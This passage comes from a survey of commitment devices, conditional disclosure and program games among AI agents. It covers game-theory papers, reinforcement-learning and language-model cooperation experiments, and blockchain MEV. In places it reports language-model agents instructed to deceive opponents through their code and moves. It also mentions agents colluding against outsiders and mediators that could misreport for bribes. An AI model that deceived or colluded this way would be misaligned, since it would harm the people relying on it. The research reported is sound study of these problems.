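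Unravelling also requires a listener who asks why the other side said nothing. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a cautious player, A, who judges each move by its worst possible outcome. In one small game, A's caution leads it to move right if the other player, B, reveals nothing, and B gets a payoff of 2. B instead chooses which of its plans to reveal, and truthfully commits to a particular reply if A moves left. This rules out the outcome A feared, so A moves left and B gets 3.

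DiGiovanni and Clifton focus on another obstacle to unravelling, which is that disclosing a useful fact may also reveal a dangerous one. In their war example, inspectors who measure country 2's army would also discover which of two places it has left undefended. Suppose that if country 1 attacks the undefended place, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.2, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.15. Without inspections, country 1 doesn't risk an attack. If a strong country 2 admits the inspectors, it gets an offer of 0.6 but then loses 0.2 in the attack, which leaves it with 0.4. War would have given it 0.6, so it keeps the inspectors out.

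AI agents may face the same problem. If an agent can prove a fact only by showing its source code or all the parameters of a neural network, it may expose weaknesses unrelated to the negotiation.

### Disclosure on conditions

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), the published version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's work, each player learns its private information, called its type, and then submits a program as its commitment device. The device contains two rules, both of which depend on the devices the other players submit. One rule determines the player's action, and the other determines which of the other players it discloses its type to.

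The equilibrium devices work as follows:

- If every other device is the agreed one, disclose to everybody and play the agreed action for the types that come to light.
- If somebody has submitted a different device, tell that player nothing, share information with the rest, and punish the deviator.

This protects the discloser in two ways. Other players learn its secret only if they are already bound to use it as agreed. A player who breaks the arrangement must also act without knowing the others' types, so it can't use that information to escape punishment.

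In the war example, country 2's program could be written to admit the inspectors only if country 1's program is bound to offer 0.65 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one, and not to attack the weak point. The countries then avoid war. A strong country 2 gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, a weak one still gets 0.2, and country 1's average rises from 0.65 to 0.69.

The folk theorem for these games shows that players can sustain any feasible payoffs, including all efficient ones, that give each type of each player at least its security level, and that no equilibrium can give any type less. A type's security level is the most a player of that type can expect when the others pool their information, hide it from the player, and choose a punishment without knowing the player's type.

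Conditional disclosure removes the waste of fighting but leaves the players to settle how to divide what is at stake, so it can also support outcomes that one side would rather avoid. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version of the war settlement, country 2 receives a share equal to its chance of winning, either 0.7 or 0.3. Country 1 then averages 0.6, less than the 0.65 it expects from its risky low offer. It accepts this because country 2's device would otherwise fight, leaving country 1 with 0.5 on average.

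The same holds for buyers and sellers. Two programs could reveal v and c to each other on condition that both are bound to trade at the midpoint whenever v is greater than c. With uniform values, they then capture the full 1/6 of expected gains from trade. But a buyer with value v expects v²/4, compared with (v − 1/4)²/2 under the best procedure without disclosure. Buyers with values above about 0.85 and sellers with costs below about 0.15 are therefore worse off, because they had gained most from the other side's ignorance. They agree to disclose only if the other side refuses to trade with anyone who doesn't.

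All of this assumes that players can verify what the others disclose. Otherwise, a buyer whose true value was 0.8 could claim it was 0.5 and benefit under the midpoint rule. Reading a program's code doesn't fully solve this, because the code can prove which limit the owner gave the program, but an owner who expects that limit to be revealed can enter a low one. The assumption is more plausible for facts that others can check independently, such as the size of an army, the contents of a database or how an invention works.

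The theorem also requires players to agree on the initial probabilities, submit their devices at the same time, and share a source of random numbers that they all trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe it as an idealised standard that neither human institutions nor AI systems currently meet.

### Commitment without conditional disclosure

Earlier results show how much the conditional element adds. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) studied players who can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their types. She found that they can reach only incentive-compatible payoffs, where no type gains by posing as another. The war settlement is not incentive compatible, because a weak country 2 would pose as strong to get the strong type's share. In the trading example, requiring incentive compatibility restores the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit of 9/64.

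In *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes studied contracts that disclose types and punish anyone who fails to do the same. Because these contracts disclose unconditionally, a deviator learns the punishers' types and can exploit them. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, this leaves a smaller set of equilibrium payoffs than either Forges's result or their own.

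| Model | Can players prove their types? | Payoffs they can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Forges | No | At least the security level, and incentive compatible |
| Peters and Szentes | Yes, but they tell everyone | A smaller set than in either of the other models |
| DiGiovanni and Clifton | Yes, on conditions they choose | At least the security level |

Players don't always need conditional disclosure. If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, ordinary unravelling would lead it to reveal its strength.

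Whether players commit before or after sharing information also matters. In *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (2016), Forges considers players who exchange information by talking and then decide whether to sign a contract. A player who can still refuse can use what it has learned to hold out for better terms. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices prevent this by binding the players before they reveal any private information.

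Conditional disclosure can benefit the agents who use it at the expense of outsiders. In a contest analysed by Kovenock, Morath and Münster, two firms bid for a prize, and both pay their bids whoever wins. If each firm's valuation s is uniform between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm discloses its valuation, each bids s²/2, and each expects to gain s²/2. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower valuation can bid nothing while the other bids a token amount, and each expects to gain almost s². The lower bids are a pure gain if the bids would have been wasted effort, but they amount to collusion against anyone who would have received them.

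### Programs that guard a secret

The devices in the folk theorem recognise only the agreed devices, so they are as brittle as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extend Oesterheld's grounded bot. Their program simulates the other programs and, if they would disclose and play the agreed action, does the same. With a small probability ε it discloses without completing these checks, and shared random numbers make all copies of the program do so at the same level of simulation.

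The drawback is a small risk of exploitation. A deviator can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of it for ε = 0.01. The program may also, with a small probability, reveal its secret to a deviator, which is a serious problem if the secret is valuable enough.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent that shows its code may also reveal its private data before any condition on disclosure applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the strategy code from the private data, so that an agent can disclose one without the other. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the commitment devices permit. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

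### Inspecting an invention before paying for it

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the sale of inventions. The name combines AI with NDA, a non-disclosure agreement. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once the investor has seen it, the inventor can't take it back. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson described this problem decades ago. Patents and NDAs help only after a breach, and the inventor then has to detect the misuse and prove it in court.

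In the model, an invention is worth ω to the investor, and the inventor can earn a fraction α of that by developing it alone. If the inventor reveals the idea, the investor can use it for free. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and earns αω, and the investor earns nothing.

The proposal moves the negotiation into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that is meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner:

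1. The inventor gives its AI agent the invention, and the investor gives its own agent a budget.
2. Inside the sealed environment, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the environment releases the invention and the payment together.
4. If either declines, the environment deletes everything.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from trade equally, as they would under the Nash bargaining solution, so the price is (1 + α)ω/2. For an invention worth 0.8 and α = 0.5, the inventor earns 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the investor earns 0.2 instead of nothing. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the environment is secure and the agents serve their owners perfectly, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium outcome.

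The agents see the whole invention because a buyer who receives only proofs of selected properties may not know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine someone who verifies that a product lifts 10,000 pounds using little petrol, expects a forklift, and receives an elephant. In some cases, merely proving that an invention is possible also gives away much of its value.

The equal split is an assumption, and an investor might try to get more than an equal share by giving its agent a small budget. With a budget of 0.45, the agent could pay at most that much for the invention worth 0.8, and the inventor would still do better than the 0.4 it could earn alone. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the inventor's agent could release only part of the invention in return, but this works only for inventions that can be divided.

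Mistakes by the agents are a larger problem than the paper's conclusions suggest. The paper calls the arrangement robust because the budget caps overpayment and the inventor's agent rejects underpayment. With an inventor's share of 60 per cent, the investor still expects a profit until errors reach 0.6 in either direction, compared with 0.4 without the cap. But the inventor's agent rejects every offer below the exact price, so if offers are as likely to be too low as too high, half of all deals fail, however small the errors. The inventor could instead accept any offer above what it would earn alone, but the investor would then have a reason to offer less.

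The hardware also limits how valuable a secret it can protect. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among providers so that stealing it would require several of them to collude. In their example, three of five providers must collude, the chance of detection is 4.4 per cent, and each provider caught loses business worth $7.5 billion. Stealing the secret is then unprofitable if it is worth less than about $1 billion. They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result is sensitive to them. The 4.4 per cent figure depends on larger conspiracies being disproportionately easy to detect. If each provider's breach were instead detected independently, at the same basic rate of 0.5 per cent, the limit would fall to about $340 million. If an invention is worth more than the limit, the inventor can still offer a part of it worth up to that amount.

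In the model, both agents know what the invention is worth once they have inspected it, so the investor has no private information. In practice, an investor may be the only one who knows how much the invention would add to its business. Unless the investor's agent had to prove that figure, it could understate it inside the sealed environment, as the buyer in the auction understates its value.

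## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Experimenters have used reinforcement learners and language models to study whether agents reach cooperative equilibria. Reinforcement learners start with roughly random behaviour and adjust it step by step to raise their own payoff. Language models start with a broad knowledge of programming and game theory and act on written instructions. Both have learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when they could predict or bind one another, though it is often unclear how much disclosure contributed. Results for chicken and bargaining are fewer and less encouraging.

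### Learners that predict each other

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, trained pairs of agents on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each could predict how the other would act towards it. The payoffs were the ones used so far, multiplied by 10 and raised by 10, so mutual cooperation gave each agent 30 and mutual defection gave each 10. Four probabilities described an agent's behaviour:

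- how often it based its move on a prediction of the other agent
- how often it cooperated when it made no prediction
- how often it cooperated after predicting cooperation
- how often it cooperated after predicting defection.

Each agent had to ignore the other with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, so that the chain of predictions would end. These four numbers can describe the grounded bot, which nearly always copies the move it predicts, so a good strategy was available. The experiment tested whether the agents would learn it.

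Pairs of simple learners ended in mutual defection. Each learner adjusted its probabilities in whichever direction raised its own payoff, as if the other agent's behaviour were fixed. Cooperation broke down even when Hutter started the learners close to the grounded bot, with the first three probabilities at about 95 per cent and the last at about 5 per cent. Against an opponent that nearly always copies, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because any defection in the chain of predictions comes back to it. Both agents therefore began to predict less often, which left each with less reason to reward the other's cooperation. Cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. It was similarly fragile among the neural networks in the similarity experiment.

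Hutter's more sophisticated learners used LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), an algorithm that estimates how the other agent will adjust its behaviour as it learns and steers that adjustment to the learner's advantage. A LOLA agent learns to return cooperation because this gives the other agent a reason to cooperate. With the best look-ahead setting, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 29.8 out of 30 over 100 runs of 1,000 steps each. When both looked ten times further ahead, the average fell to 23.9.

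Cooperation required both prediction and foresight. In this game an agent gains 10 by defecting, whatever the other does. If the agents could not predict each other, one agent's actions would not change what the other learned, and foresight would be useless. Only the simple transparent learners in Hutter's paper failed to reach cooperation, although *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites the paper as showing that transparent learners in general do not reach it.

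Hutter also considered the owners who choose the learning algorithms. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best setting for foresight did about as well as any other against every opponent tested, so owners had no reason to keep outdoing each other. However, the agents had an exact formula for both players' payoffs, and each could calculate how the other would learn as well as how it would act. Two companies that disclosed only their agents' finished programs would not provide this information.

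### Contracts among learning agents

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents make contracts. One agent proposes payments that depend on the agents' actions, and the contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. The agents can still take any action, but the contract changes their rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract can make a defector pay a cooperator 1.5. This is like the fine described earlier, except that the other player receives the payment.

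Payments are especially useful when one agent has to do the unpleasant work. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so no selfish agent would bind itself to clean while the others ate. A contract can pay the cleaning agent for each piece of waste it removes. In another game, an ambulance is stuck behind ordinary cars where the road narrows. The ambulance loses 100 for every moment of delay and each car loses only 1, so the ambulance can pay the cars enough to let it through and still come out ahead.

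Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with groups of two, four and eight agents, and ran each combination five times. For comparison, they trained agents that learned separately, agents that could give each other gifts, and a central controller that chose everyone's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led groups of all three sizes to the best joint outcome. Separate learners and agents that could give gifts did far worse. Gifts are voluntary when given, so allowing them does not change the game's equilibria.

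Contracts were harder to learn in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to judge proposals before they knew how to behave under them. The agents therefore trained in two stages. For the first nine-tenths of training, they practised under randomly drawn contracts, and for the rest they learned which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, contracts did at least as well as the central controller in the three more complex games, except in a version of an apple-harvesting game with so much space that two agents hardly got in each other's way. The agents may still have fallen short of the best possible outcome, because the controller they were compared with had to learn to choose among a huge number of combined actions and sometimes chose poorly.

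The paper also proves that, if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest total payoff. In program games, by contrast, mutual defection is always an equilibrium. But the proof requires that only one agent propose a contract, which the others can only accept or reject. They accept any contract that leaves them no worse off, so the proposer can keep the whole gain. If more than one agent can propose contracts, inefficient equilibria may return.

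Christoffersen and colleagues also designed the terms of the contracts by hand. In the harvesting game, the contract penalised an agent for eating an apple with fewer than four others close by, because apples grow back faster in clusters. The agents only had to settle the size of the penalty, not work out what behaviour caused the problem or how to describe it in a contract. Nobody could break a contract once it was in force.

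### Reading another agent's program

Before language models, programs that analysed their opponents' code had little practical success. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts that programs in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament received each other's source code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a successor tournament instead provided a safe way to simulate opponents. In the game the paper proposes, players write their strategies in ordinary prose and a language model interprets them. The paper argues that two strategies with similar conditions for cooperating will recognise each other even if their texts differ, whereas CliqueBot requires identical texts.

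Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to find the correct answers.

A model might recognise a famous strategy from its name without understanding the code. The researchers therefore made a second version of the programs without comments or informative strategy names, and a third in which meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

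| Model | Original code | Strategy names masked | All names obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2, told to reason step by step | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1, told to reason step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, told to reason step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

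The best models did not depend much on names, since obfuscation lowered their scores by only a few points. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

An accuracy of 84 per cent would be enough to support cooperation in a simple case. Suppose that each player in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma used so far judges correctly, with probability a, whether the other will cooperate, and cooperates only if it expects cooperation. A player that cooperates then gets 3a − 1 on average, and one that defects gets 3(1 − a), so cooperating is better if a is above 2/3.

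But this calculation assumes that opponents do not write code to mislead the reader. The programmers who wrote the 239 programs had no reason to deceive a language model, and a determined opponent could disguise code more thoroughly than by replacing names with random strings. The test also covered behaviour towards only one, very simple opponent. In a program game, an agent has to predict how a program will respond to another program that is also reading the first one's code.

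### Programs rewritten after every match

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language model agents, all using Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. For each match, an agent described a strategy in words and implemented it in Python. The program received the opponent's current code as input and played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could study the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers carried out ten runs of ten matches each.

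The experiments used two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point by taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of that colour, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. Tit for tat and similar strategies for the prisoner's dilemma are common in the text that language models learn from, but the Coin Game requires an agent to work out how to coordinate in space.

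Each agent followed one of three instructions. Payoff-maximising agents tried to score as many points as possible. Cooperative agents also tried to score highly, but without deceiving or exploiting the opponent. Deceptive agents were free to mislead the opponent whenever this helped, including in how they presented their code.

Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents, which the payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited moderately. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and classified the changes. In its classification, cooperative agents mostly added defences, while deceptive agents most often tried to exploit a weakness and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Only 9.9 per cent of the responses were classified as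 unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced where each program used the opponent's code and found that this use peaked in the first match and then dropped sharply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's earlier moves. In the Coin Game, the programs grew more complex for most of the run. One deceptive agent wrote a program that listed its possible moves, predicted a greedy reply to each, and chose the move with the best result.

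The repetition makes it hard to say what code disclosure contributed. Within a match, a program could punish a defection in the next round without reading any code. Between matches, an agent could respond to bad treatment by writing a harsher program. Either kind of retaliation can support cooperation among agents that know nothing about each other's code. The agents did study each other's previous programs, so disclosure may have helped them adapt, but the main results include no comparison with agents that could see only the moves. A better test would be a prisoner's dilemma played once, with programs that could not be revised, in which only some pairs could read each other's code.

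To see which type would do best in the long run, the researchers used replicator dynamics to simulate a population that began with equal numbers of the three types. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over the whole population. The prisoner's dilemma had one stable outcome dominated by cooperative agents and another dominated by deceptive ones.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compared only three instructions to one language model. An agent with a different instruction or model might have done better.

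### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compare four ways of supporting cooperation among language models. They leave games with code disclosure to future work, but two of the mechanisms use binding commitments whose terms everyone can read in advance:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember each other's recent moves.
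- **Reputation:** players meet new partners each round and see their records. In one version the record covers only the partner's own interactions, and in the other it also covers those of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan is public.
- **Contracts:** players can agree to payments that depend on their actions.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and then voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. An agent could still refuse to delegate to the winning mediator or to sign the winning contract.

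The researchers tested the mechanisms in four games. In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and the other agent gains 2. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. The fourth game is a trust game in which both players act at the same time.

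The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. The researchers tried every combination of models three times, with random rematching under the reputation mechanism, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Without any mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

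The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average. Zero per cent is the payoff from universal defection, and 100 per cent is the payoff from full cooperation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
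| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, if players under repetition and reputation are likely enough to play again. The results still range from 23 to 80 per cent, so a folk theorem is a poor guide to how well a mechanism will work with actual agents.

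Contracts did better than mediators on average, mainly because of the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was good. Agents accepted winning contracts more reliably and then had an easier decision, because a good contract makes cooperation the best action whatever the others do. In the trust game, simple repetition did better than both contracts and mediators.

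Most of the proposals were sound, and one good proposal was often enough because the agents could vote for it. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two games. Of the proposed contracts, 94 per cent in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, with success rates of 83 per cent for Claude's contracts and 50 to 67 per cent for those of the other models.

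Contracts also redistributed the gains. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that each player gets if everyone contributes. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 that each gets if nobody contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts, and an agent that signs too readily can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Both averages are very uncertain (±0.29 for Qwen3-30B and ±0.62 for Claude), so a few lopsided contracts may explain them.

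More information about other agents did not always help. The models cooperated less when they had records of a partner's earlier partners, although in theory players in a reputation system may need these records to tell whether the partner exploited someone or punished a defector. The models also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history.

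The mechanisms ranked differently in a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gave each player 5 points. The models averaged 3.67 points without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 and 4.96 with the two versions of reputation. Contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which each averaged 3.53 with them. The ranking is consistent with the theory that hunters need only reassurance about each other, which a record of past behaviour can provide. Contracts may also have been too complicated for the weaker models.

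Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. Without a mechanism, the average gain from cooperation fell from 7 to 2 per cent. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 99 per cent. When the researchers had another model analyse the agents' reasoning, it found that the agents most often cited their own payoffs and the logic of equilibrium. The mechanisms therefore seem to have made cooperation profitable without depending on the models being kind.

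That is a good sign for mediators and contracts, but the simulated population could only choose among the same six models, none of which had been trained specifically to exploit the mechanisms. The researchers leave that test to future work. The experiment also guaranteed that mediators would follow their plans and that agents would make the agreed payments. Nobody tested code disclosure under the same conditions, so we cannot tell whether it would have done better or worse than contracts.

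Results from language models may also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) checks for this by keeping a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed while varying the agents' personas, the wording of the instructions and the format in which agents see past moves, with 30 simulations of each version. *CoopEval* used neutral labels for actions so that models would be less likely to recognise the games, and varied some features of repetition and reputation. But it ran each combination only three times, so its averages over many combinations are more reliable than its results for any one pairing of models.

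### Chicken and bargaining

These studies test bargaining much less than the prisoner's dilemma. Neither *CoopEval* nor Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested a bargaining game, although the agents in *CoopEval* had to agree on the terms of contracts. The most relevant evidence, from older experiments with learning agents, suggests that methods that work in the prisoner's dilemma do not work in bargaining.

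Hutter trained the same transparent learners on a game of chicken. Each driver got 30 if both yielded and −30 if they crashed. If only one drove on, it got 40 and the other got 0. When simple learners played, one learned to always drive on and the other to always yield, so they averaged 20. LOLA agents at the setting that had worked best in the prisoner's dilemma averaged about 21, well below the 30 they would have got if both had yielded.

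In chicken, agents used foresight to gain at the other driver's expense. A LOLA agent with the best setting averaged 33 against one that looked less far ahead, which got about 10. With a related algorithm called SOS, the agent that looked further ahead won by learning to drive on regardless of what it predicted, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel. But an agent that looked too far ahead averaged only 1 against an agent with the best setting.

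The worst results came when both agents looked far ahead and used a simplified version of either algorithm. Each expected the other to give way, so both could learn to drive on and get −30. Theorists expect the same crash when two sides rush to commit. Although the agents could predict each other's actions perfectly, they were wrong about how those actions would change.

Agents can also fail to agree because their designers have different ideas of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn separately and then meet. In one game, the players choose between two agreements, B and S, and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

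| Bargaining game | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A designer who wants the highest total payoff will train an agent to choose B, which gives the two players a total of 5. A designer who cares most about the worse-off player will train it to choose S, which gives each player 2. The Nash bargaining solution is to toss a coin between B and S, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. All three standards are reasonable, but if one agent is trained to insist on B and the other on S, both will get 0.

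The researchers tested two algorithms on a repeated version of this game and on a version of the Coin Game in which the players must act together to collect some coins, which benefit one player more than the other. The algorithms were LOLA and a form of tit for tat that first learns to maximise a chosen standard of fairness and then punishes any departure from it. They failed to cooperate when they could settle on different standards, even though each agent knew the other's payoffs. Reading the other agent's code would have revealed its standard of fairness too, but one of the agents would still have had to give way.

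Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could follow more than one standard and look for one that both sides accepted. These agents cooperated significantly more, but they were also easier to exploit, like the flexible programs in the scheduling game. If the row player accepts either agreement, a column player that insists on S gets 2 instead of 1.

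## Observations of blockchain contracts and pricing algorithms

Software on blockchains and at online retailers already makes visible commitments with real money. On blockchains, much of the harm comes from outsiders who read a commitment before it takes effect. Commitments made by pricing software can benefit sellers at their customers' expense.

### Smart contracts and the order of transactions

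A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program on that record. For example, a smart contract can act as a currency exchange that sets its prices with a formula. Anyone can read the program, the network runs it as written, and its author can't change it later unless the code allows it. This makes smart contracts the closest thing in everyday use to the programs in a program game.

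A smart contract binds its author to what the code does, even if the author intended something else. In June 2016, an attacker took more than four million ether, then worth about $60 million, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* recounts that the fund's code did not match its intended design. Ethereum's community changed the blockchain's software to undo the damage, and the chain split in two. A smart contract is therefore binding only as long as the people who run the network do not override it.

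To trade through a contract, a user sends a transaction, which usually waits in a public pool until a block producer adds it to the next block. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), an analysis by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains that block producers can choose the order of transactions because no single queue fixes it. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit that they or others can make by reordering, inserting or leaving out transactions.

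The best-known method is the sandwich attack. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from 10 May 2025, when a trader offered 0.83 ether for a token called RATO. An attacker bought 319 million RATO just before the trade, which raised the price, so the trader got about 157 million RATO instead of 167 million. The attacker sold its RATO right after the trade and gained about $128.

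A pending order usually states the worst price the trader will accept, which is the kind of limit a buyer would want to hide in a negotiation. The attacker can push the price towards that limit. Other forms of MEV can be useful. For example, arbitrageurs buy a currency on one exchange and sell it for more on another, which brings the two prices together.

### How much money is involved

Estimates differ because they count different things. ESMA compiles figures from Flashbots, which develops software for extracting MEV, and from the data firms EigenPhi and Sorella Labs. Mancino and Sevim's (2026) research survey, *SoK*, reports a separate figure for arbitrage between decentralised exchanges, which run as smart contracts, and centralised exchanges, which companies operate.

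| Measure, for Ethereum | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to block producers, including ordinary tips (Flashbots) | September 2022 to June 2024 | $1.1 billion |
| Revenue from arbitrage and sandwich attacks (EigenPhi) | December 2022 to January 2025 | $963 million |
| Revenue including arbitrage with centralised exchanges (Sorella Labs) | From September 2022 | $1.26 billion |
| Arbitrage between centralised and decentralised exchanges only | August 2023 to March 2025 | $233.8 million |

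The amounts overlap, so they can't be added up. The Flashbots figure is about 0.12 per cent of the trading volume on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges over the same period. EBA and ESMA (2025), the EU's banking and securities regulators, put total MEV profits on Ethereum since 2020 at between $1.1 billion and $3 billion.

Sandwich attacks averaged more than 4,400 a day between October 2022 and September 2024. CoinTurk's *MEV botunda 7,5 milyon dolarlık açık ortaya çıktı! Perde arkasında neler yaşandı?* cites a later estimate by Cointelegraph Research of 60,000 to 90,000 a month between November 2024 and October 2025, or roughly 2,000 to 3,000 a day. Cointelegraph Research also estimates that the attacks cost traders about $60 million a year and links about 70 per cent of them to a single bot, Jaredfromsubway.eth. The apparent fall may be partly due to different counting methods, although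 ESMA also finds a downward trend in revenue from these attacks.

Competition often leads the bots that find the opportunities to pay most of their revenue, sometimes 90 per cent or more, to whoever controls the order of transactions. This resembles the formal model of ordered contracts, in which the player who commits first can take most of the gain. The business is also concentrated. Two firms assembled 88 per cent of Ethereum's blocks in October 2024, according to a press report that ESMA cites. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) finds that three traders with ties to leading block builders dominate arbitrage between centralised and decentralised exchanges.

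### Privacy

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) uses this record to look for weaknesses in proposals for cooperation between AI agents. In its account, MEV arises when the mediator that makes everyone's commitments binding has interests of its own. A block producer can read other traders' orders, simulate the results as often as it likes, and insert its own order at the best moment.

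In the trust game, simulation helped both players because the trustor's best response to an honest program was to trust it. But a block producer who can read a trader's order may do best by exploiting it, and the trader can't prevent this once the order is public.

An obvious remedy is to hide orders until they take effect. Some networks process transactions separately and then record the results on Ethereum. Many of these networks have no public pool, and a single operator holds the pending orders. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found no evidence of sustained or economically meaningful sandwich attacks on the networks it examined. However, *There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes how bots there have adapted by submitting speculative transactions that check for opportunities while they run, which the bots can afford because fees are low.

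Hiding orders protects traders only if the operator doesn't exploit the orders itself or sell others access to them. On another blockchain, Solana, much of the sandwiching came from a private pool that a single entity ran. ESMA reports that one program there carried out 1.55 million sandwich transactions in 30 days, for a profit of $13.4 million.

Another approach, called blind ordering, hides the orders from the block producer too. Traders submit sealed orders, which become readable only after the block producer has fixed their positions. This follows the same principle as DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure, since traders reveal their information only once the other side can no longer use it against them. ESMA warns that visible details such as the fee or the sender's address may still reveal enough for an attack.

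AI agents would face a similar problem. Hutter's LOLA agents could cooperate because they knew each other's learning methods, but companies may refuse to publish their agents' parameters. Sun and colleagues expect these companies to let a mediator vouch for them instead. The mediator could take bribes to misreport the parameters, and no single agent would have the evidence to prove it.

### Integrity and manipulation

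A commitment also needs a way to make sure the agent keeps it. Sun and colleagues distinguish cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly from monitoring with penalties for cheating. Most existing systems rely on penalties because proofs require much more computation. But a penalty won't deter an agent that can gain far more than the penalty by cheating.
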